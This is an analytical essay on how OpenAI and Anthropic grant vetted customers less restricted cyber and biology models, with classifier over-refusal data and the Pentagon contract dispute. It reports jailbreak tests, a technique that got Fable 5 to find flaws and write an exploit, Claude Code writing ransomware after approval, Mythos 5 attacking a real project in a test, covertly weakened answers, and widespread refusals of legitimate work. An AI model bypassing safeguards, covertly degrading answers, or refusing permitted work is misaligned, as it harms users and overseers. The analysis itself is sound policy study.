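A security researcher described a failed application on OpenAI's developer forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher worked for a large company but applied as an individual, for personal research. Persona's identity check succeeded, but OpenAI told the researcher that either it could not verify their identity or the account was ineligible. A support employee replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team had been approved after a few attempts on different devices. Anthropic's comparable programme had accepted the researcher immediately.

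This is one person's account, and the rejection may have had a reason that OpenAI did not want to reveal. The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by first applying through the wrong form. If that is right, the decision depended more on which form the researcher happened to use first than on the risk of granting access.

The researcher also wrote that only the lack of access kept them from buying a more expensive Codex plan. OpenAI therefore had a small financial reason to grant access but refused. This is weak evidence of integrity, because the refusal seems to have come from an automated process rather than from someone weighing safety against a sale. A large company with an account team would presumably have had someone to contact.

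OpenAI has since relaxed the rule on retries slightly. According to its troubleshooting guide, applicants can try again if the system offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker who knew the exact checks could prepare for them. An appeal to a human reviewer would help honest applicants without revealing much about the checks.

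The process has also failed on a larger scale. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but does not explain in its guide whether the fault had given reduced refusals to people who should have failed verification. OpenAI was willing to take unlocked behaviour away from paying customers, which Luka had found hard to do with Replika.

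### The four tests applied

On the first test, Daybreak's conditions track risk better than X's subscription fee or Google's invoiced billing did. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security work, the tasks it has in mind and the account it will use, and it sets stricter requirements for the models that answer more requests. A basic ID check reveals little about an individual's intentions, but Blue also unlocks very little of the most dangerous material. The conditions track risk least well where the outcome depends on a person's employer.

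The second test is whether OpenAI refuses some requests however much a customer pays. In May it still listed credential theft among the things it blocks for vetted defenders, but its examples from August show how hard it is to separate credential theft from permitted work. One prompt asked for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, which websites use to keep people logged in. GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without Blue, refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help.

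A security team might use such a tool to test its own laptops, and a thief might use it to take over a stranger's accounts. OpenAI's policy forbids the second use even for Red customers, because it defines abuse by malicious intent or lack of authorisation. But the model can't verify that a customer has authorisation. For techniques like this one, OpenAI now relies on what the customer has promised instead of having the model refuse, although some safeguards and refusals remain even under Red.

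On the third test, monitoring seems to increase with the level of access, at least at the highest level. In April OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI may see less of who is asking and why. By 11 August it was offering both levels through Amazon's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Daybreak does not include zero data retention by default, but customers can apply for it separately. To use it with GPT-6 Cyber, they must set up Private Safety Processing, which is presumably the alert system that OpenAI has been testing. The help pages do not mention the same requirement for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

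The fourth test concerns baseline refusals, and there is no sign that OpenAI has loosened them for the general public to sell more. The classifiers that came with Trusted Access and the stricter setting for flagged users in GPT-6 Astra suggest that it has tightened them. OpenAI has also allowed some outside scrutiny of its permissive models by giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes, which were to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

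The damaged-goods theory suggests the opposite worry, that OpenAI could become too tolerant of false refusals in the public version because they bring customers to Daybreak. In the React example, the public model's warning ended with "To get authorized for security work, join the Trusted Access for Cyber program." The message resembles the one X showed to free users of Grok, except that this one leads to an identity check and a review. It is also useful to a defender who didn't know the programme existed. To find out whether public users are getting unnecessary refusals for Daybreak's benefit, researchers could send the same harmless security questions to each new public model and see whether the refusal rate falls as the classifiers improve.

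## Anthropic's public and restricted versions of one model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, had classifiers that blocked most work on computer security, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, was the same model with some of those classifiers removed. The only difference for a customer who moved from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 was therefore fewer refusals. Anthropic's approach was simpler than OpenAI's, which required training separate models to give vetted security teams most of what they asked for.

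### From Project Glasswing to a public release

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers got a model with similar skills. By early June the project had about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

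Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by harvesting its outputs. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 with the cyber classifiers off. Anthropic also planned to give a few biologists a version with the biology and chemistry classifiers off but the cyber classifiers still on. Approval in one field would therefore not lift restrictions in another, much like the separate permissions Wybitul proposed.

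Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was twice the price of Opus 4.8 and less than half that of Mythos Preview. In the theory of damaged goods, the seller profits by charging more for the undamaged version. Anthropic charged the same for both, so it had little to gain from making Fable 5 needlessly restrictive to push customers towards Mythos 5. It could still gain if customers with access to Mythos 5 used the model more or signed larger contracts.

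Anthropic also earned nothing directly from refusals at first. Under the launch terms in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier refused before the model had written any output. The company has since begun charging for requests that its biology classifier refuses at that point.

### Why the first filters were so broad

Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false refusals, and it doesn't show how unevenly refusals were spread across users. Suppose biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions included a fallback. The overall rate would be only 3.6% even if nobody else had one. Biologists did face roughly that rate, since Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost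 all biology queries blocked. The launch "was swiftly greeted with a backlash" from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Anthropic said that a more accurate biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It preferred to let everyone else use the model in the meantime. The wish to release early led to more refusals because a broad filter was quicker to build than an exact one, although the usual worry is that commercial pressure will make a company refuse too little. Anthropic could start selling its best model sooner, but biologists had legitimate requests refused.

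The broad filters worked well against attackers in early tests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made some progress towards one in a short trial before the launch.

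One of the new safeguards looked partly like protection from competitors. When a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 would give a less effective answer without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic as estimating that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and as noting that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. A refusal that also hinders the seller's rivals calls for more openness than usual, even though slowing down reckless AI developers may be a reasonable safety aim. Here, customers could not tell whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened.

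Within two days, the company told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison would have preferred it to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Nearly three weeks offline

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to withhold them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its billing and account records evidently lacked the customer information needed for a more selective suspension.

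Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit.

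Anthropic argued that the technique had reached only the classifier's "safety margin". This is a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, so that someone who gets slightly past it still obtains nothing dangerous. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than earlier models, which is another reason it produced so many false refusals.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to some US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company promised the government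 early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

By its own account, then, Anthropic tightened the baseline against a technique that gave attackers nothing they could not get from cheaper models. The loss of all sales of its best model for nearly three weeks probably explains this better than risk alone. A government that can stop sales overnight has far more influence over a company than one that may fine it two years later, as Italy fined Luka. The change mostly hurt ordinary programmers, who got more false refusals.

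Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low for added ability, and a shared scale might have made the government's reaction milder.

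### Mythos behind a product

In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's capabilities without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model. Customers on the Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary token usage under the customer's existing plan, not as a separate add-on.

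This is a sensible way to separate a capability from control over it, though not a perfectly safe one. A thief with stolen source code could use the same list to find where to attack. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but an Enterprise contract identifies the customer without proving that they own the code.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals who need to work with the model directly can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. At first the programme had one level of access and covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Individuals with a Pro subscription could then apply for the successor to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to about 200 organisations four months earlier.

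The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
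| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Account needed | Any paid plan, or API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both requirements on 15 December.

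Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that they are a real testing business or team. A security firm can qualify with one item from a list, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with nothing on the list needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, must show that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Organisations must also attest that they use background checks and company-controlled devices, among other precautions.

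A client reference or test report is stronger evidence than a CVE credit, because it shows that somebody has trusted the firm with this kind of work. A CVE credit shows that a firm can find flaws, and a criminal group with a registered company might earn one by reporting a single flaw honestly. None of this evidence depends on how much the applicant spends with Anthropic, so a two-person firm that Microsoft would have turned away as "Unmanaged" could qualify.

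Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Applicants must prove that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and list the work that Red Team Access does not let them do. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, since most operators need only defensive tools.

According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without reapproval for current models. They had already passed a selection, but for a different purpose, and some may not test critical infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are members and also sell Claude through their clouds, so some customers that skipped the new review are among Anthropic's most important business partners.

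Other rules work against revenue. The same October version warned that Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or police customers, because the capabilities might be passed on or put to other uses. Such organisations can have large budgets, so a company that cared only about sales would not have discouraged them.

The programme also treats rejected applicants better than OpenAI's Daybreak does. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, and anyone who asks for too high a tier gets a lower one if they qualify for it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

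Approved customers need further permission to use the programme to serve clients. A security firm's staff may use Claude on a client's systems if Anthropic approves that service and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

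### What the account requirements achieve

People on the free plan cannot join. Anthropic already asks individuals for a photo ID, so a card number adds little evidence of identity. The payment requirement makes more sense as a way to cover costs, since Mythos is presumably expensive to run. Even Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits to use it. The requirement has more to do with revenue than risk, but it is not a paid unlock, because nobody can pay to skip the check. It mostly hurts students and volunteers, though some of them may benefit from the $35 million in credits that Anthropic has set aside for organisations that help secure free software.

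Anthropic requires an Enterprise or API account for the higher tiers. This resembles Microsoft's preference for managed customers, but Anthropic has a better reason for it. An Enterprise administrator can limit the unlock to certain roles, and an API administrator can limit it to a separate workspace. Customers on the Team plan, which Anthropic sells to smaller groups, have no such control. If an API customer exceeds the cap on users, all its workspaces lose access until the customer is back under the cap. API customers pay for what they use, so a small testing firm does not need a large contract.

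By the same reasoning, Team customers should not be able to get Defense Access either. Approval lifts the safeguards for every user on the account, including people who never do security work. Anthropic advises companies to limit access to the employees who need it, which they can't do on a Team plan. Defense Access covers less dangerous work than the other tiers, but a thief could still reach it by stealing any employee's password and second proof of identity.

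### Exemptions from data retention

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic keep their prompts and replies for a time, except organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models. Those organisations can use every model in the programme for internal work with zero data retention. The exemption is meant for customers whose legal or privacy obligations make retention difficult. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic or its cloud partner contacts eligible organisations, and others can request the exemption through a form.

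Anthropic relaxed its blanket 30-day data retention rule at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to complaints from business customers and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about a replacement, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These banks had a good argument, because strict rules govern who may see some of their information, but a competitor would also have welcomed their business.

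The exemption weakens monitoring where it matters most. A bank's red team could have permission to write exploits while Anthropic keeps none of its prompts. Classifiers still check each request, but Anthropic loses the record it wanted for spotting misuse spread over many sessions. A duty of confidentiality is a reason to keep logs away from Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't protect against a customer's dishonest employee or a stolen account. OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Cyber, whose users must set up automated safety alerts if they want zero data retention.

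The programme requires human review of automated safety alerts by default, but Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, does not yet support it. For now, Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that have a retention exemption, and these customers are monitored less. Customers without an exemption have to join by another route, such as Anthropic's own API, even if they would accept full monitoring. This makes some technical sense, because exempt customers would not have had human review anyway, but it is the opposite of keeping more records on customers with more access.

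Anthropic describes the exemption as temporary. Its replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the free system of customer-held logs that Anthropic announced in September. The company had hoped to make it broadly available in the autumn, but in early December customers in the programme were still waiting. Until it is generally released, the size of the gap depends on how many exemptions Anthropic grants.

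### Limits that apply in every tier

Anthropic keeps some activities off limits for every customer: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a website or network with traffic), damage to the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule will catch only attackers who reveal their intentions. The programme also leaves the safeguards for other fields, including biology, in place for everyone.

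A rule of this kind is only useful if the model or its classifiers enforce it. In April, Helton (2026) described a case where they did not, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. A classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had blocked a routine question about settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes. Helton applied to the programme and was approved within a few days, with a warning that some things, such as writing ransomware, would remain blocked. Claude Code then wrote ransomware anyway. Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust" and that the ban was not binding in practice.

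This was one person's test of an older model, before Anthropic introduced the three tiers. The new evidence requirements address part of the complaint, because a similar applicant would now have to prove much more before getting permission to write attack tools. They don't address the rest, because vetting can reduce the number of people who would misuse an unlock but cannot make a ban work. Approved customers could easily repeat Helton's test on the current models, and the result would be more useful than any list of prohibited uses.

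Anthropic has responded more directly to complaints about false refusals. It admits that its classifiers are stricter than ideal and warns that even approved customers may have permitted work blocked while it improves the classifiers. Helton's experience suggests that the blocking was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax, since Claude blocked a harmless question before the approval and answered a prohibited request after it.

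Customers with reduced safeguards also depend more on the model itself to avoid harmful actions. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while its cyber safeguards were off. The test did not involve customer use, but it suggests that a company cannot rely on a model to avoid harmful actions without safeguards, however carefully it has vetted the customer.

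### Exceptions for biologists

Anthropic has been slower to lift its biology safeguards. It introduced stricter protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. But when it offered grants for work on rare diseases in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that projects likely to trip its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Applicants have to describe their projects, so the company learns something about the purpose of the work, and it gives grant recipients credits instead of charging them.

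The August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still would not do professional research in fields such as virology and drug design. In late August Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme, run with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. In early September IntuitionLabs described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. The programme now offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

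When a company grants access by invitation rather than by published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the safest laboratories or the most valuable customers. Caution is still easy to justify, because nobody can recall a virus the way a company can repair its software after an attack.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a way to decide which biology questions should depend on verification. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and several AI firms helped pay for the project but had no say in its questions or analysis. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three sets:

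- 249 questions concern the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. Models should refuse these for everyone, and developers should remove the material from training data. The only exception would be for researchers who test whether the removal worked.
- 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise their work should get answers.
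- 144 are harmless, though many come close to risky subjects. Models should answer these for anyone.

Marshall and colleagues then tested 52 models from ten developers on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4% of the 398 questions in the first two sets. It also answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered over 98%. Its false refusals were mostly on subjects close to the boundary, so they would have affected microbiologists much more than schoolchildren.

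Sonnet 4.6 refused so many of the 398 questions that it must have refused at least 90% of the dual-use ones, even if every question it didn't refuse was dual-use. Verified scientists should be able to ask those questions, so a working verification programme could unblock a lot of legitimate research. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5's biology queries at launch, refused about 95% of the risky questions and was among the models that most often refused harmless ones. A biologist whose question Fable 5 refused could therefore get a second refusal from Opus 4.8.

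A model can refuse more risky questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Between two runs of the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of risky questions from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its refusals of harmless ones hardly changed. Google had presumably improved its safeguards in between. Anthropic's August update reduced false refusals, and both cases suggest that sellers can often fix a filter for everyone before they sell or grant exceptions to it.

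Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that verification would be difficult. Scientists might share their logins, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, impostors could fake an affiliation, and checking identity does not establish intent. Security programmes face much the same problems, but biology has less room for mistakes.

A single company's refusals also have limited effect when other models answer the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, answered 379 of the 398 risky questions in at least four of ten tries. BioTIER records whether a model answers, not how well, so some of those answers may have been wrong or useless. Refusals on a much stronger model like Mythos may therefore still deny an attacker something important. For questions that weaker models can answer well, refusals mainly inconvenience scientists who would rather use Claude.

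## Government customers that ask for restrictions to be removed

Anthropic runs programmes that lift some refusals for security teams and biologists, on conditions it sets. A large government has the money and legal power to try to set the conditions itself. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to ban the company's products from every federal agency and to stop defence contractors from doing any business with it.

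### The exemption Anthropic had already granted

Anthropic's published policy lets it tailor its use restrictions for selected government agencies. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 its terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a human decision).

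This was already a broad exemption. A private security firm may use Claude to attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it, and must first give Anthropic evidence of its credentials. The department qualified because of its public mission and legal powers. Government agencies are less risky in one way, because they answer to courts and legislators, but a government that misuses AI can also harm far more people than a security firm can.

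In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

### Limits in the contract and refusals in the model

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and the military version has weaker forms of at least two of them.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
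|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic provides separate models for national security users |
| Safeguards during use | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

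The two bans were part of the usage policy, so they depended on the customer keeping its promise. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. An official who used Claude for mass surveillance would have broken a contract, but Anthropic might never have found out. Even Microsoft's waivers leave automated checks in place that can alert the company. Classified work may make this secrecy unavoidable, but as a result Anthropic monitored one of its most powerful customers the least and gave it an exemption that Anthropic had no technical means of revoking.

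If Anthropic had signed the department's terms, Claude Gov would still have answered and refused the same prompts the next day, because changing a contract does not change the model. Anthropic cannot update a deployed model piece by piece, so it would have had to train a new one to change those refusals.

A model can also refuse work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The CDC was a legitimate customer whose requests were wrongly refused, much like the biologists who tried to use Fable 5.

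In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly train a future model to follow its own "moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the new terms would not have removed the department's concern. The department and its cloud providers already reduce this risk by evaluating each new Claude model before approving it for use, and a deployed model doesn't change on its own. But testing can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

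### The demand for any lawful use

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

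From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

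On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive government systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

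Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

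### Two courts, opposite conclusions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each of the two laws had its own procedure for a challenge. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The administration then removed its labels and let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the second law. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The designation still barred defence contractors from using Claude on the department's contracts.

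Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years, and during that time it had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin also noted that the government no longer relied on its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation.

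The D.C. Circuit panel ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

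Katsas's concern applies better to a model's trained refusals than to Anthropic's two contractual bans. A contract clause cannot shut anything down, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do so either. A model that unexpectedly refuses an order could wreck an operation, but a rival company's model could do the same, whatever its contract permits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since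 2018.

Unless the full court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the federal government and the order for contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters and Congress can remove or restrain the officials who decide how to fight a war, but have no such control over Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in Thayer's view, a company cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

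There is also a practical argument for removing the restrictions. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. The term "mass surveillance" is also vague, so officials might avoid useful and legitimate work for fear of breaching the contract.

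Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. A lawful use can still be reckless if the model is likely to misidentify a target. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is weaker. An agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records that its staff could never read and combine, but a model could do it in hours. If the law was written on the assumption that this was impossible, "any lawful use" offers less protection than it seems to. The executive also first decides what the law allows, often in secret.

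The reliability argument seems to me the stronger of the two because evidence could settle it. The department could test whether a model is reliable enough for a given weapon, and Anthropic would have less reason to refuse as its models improved. The surveillance question is about what the law should permit, which Congress should decide, though a company need not supply the tools in the meantime.

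Under either argument, a supplier has no real veto while the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. "Veto" would be more accurate if only one company had a model that the military needed. Lin agrees with Thayer that the department is free to choose its supplier. The remaining dispute is whether the government may punish a company for declining, beyond taking its business elsewhere.

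### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January is the clearest official statement of the terms, because it covers all of the department's AI service contracts. Any agreement that Google, OpenAI or xAI has signed since then should therefore include the clause that Anthropic rejected. In the February meeting, Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

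OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes while respecting OpenAI's own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it would back with technical safeguards. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

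Amodei may have been right about the particular safeguards, which outsiders can't inspect. But a working classifier under a permissive contract could stop more than a strict clause if the supplier can't check compliance with it. OpenAI's arrangement could then cause the problem that worried Katsas. If its safeguards blocked a lawful operation, the model would be refusing work that the department's contract permitted.

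| Company | Known position on military use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted most lawful uses, but kept contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Accepted all lawful purposes, and said its own limits and technical safeguards would remain |
| Google and xAI | Subject to the department's rule that new AI contracts must allow any lawful use |

### What refusing cost Anthropic

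The military agreement was the smaller part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told Lin's court that, if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. It also expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value.

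Those figures are a litigant's forecast, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. Defense News reported in September that Anthropic put its losses from the designation in the billions, but the losses described in Lin's ruling are much smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried or unsure about being associated with it. Losses may have grown since the September ruling. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

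A cautious estimate would therefore put the loss so far at tens of millions of dollars at least, counting the unused part of the military agreement. It could be far more, depending on how many contractors left and how much they would have spent.

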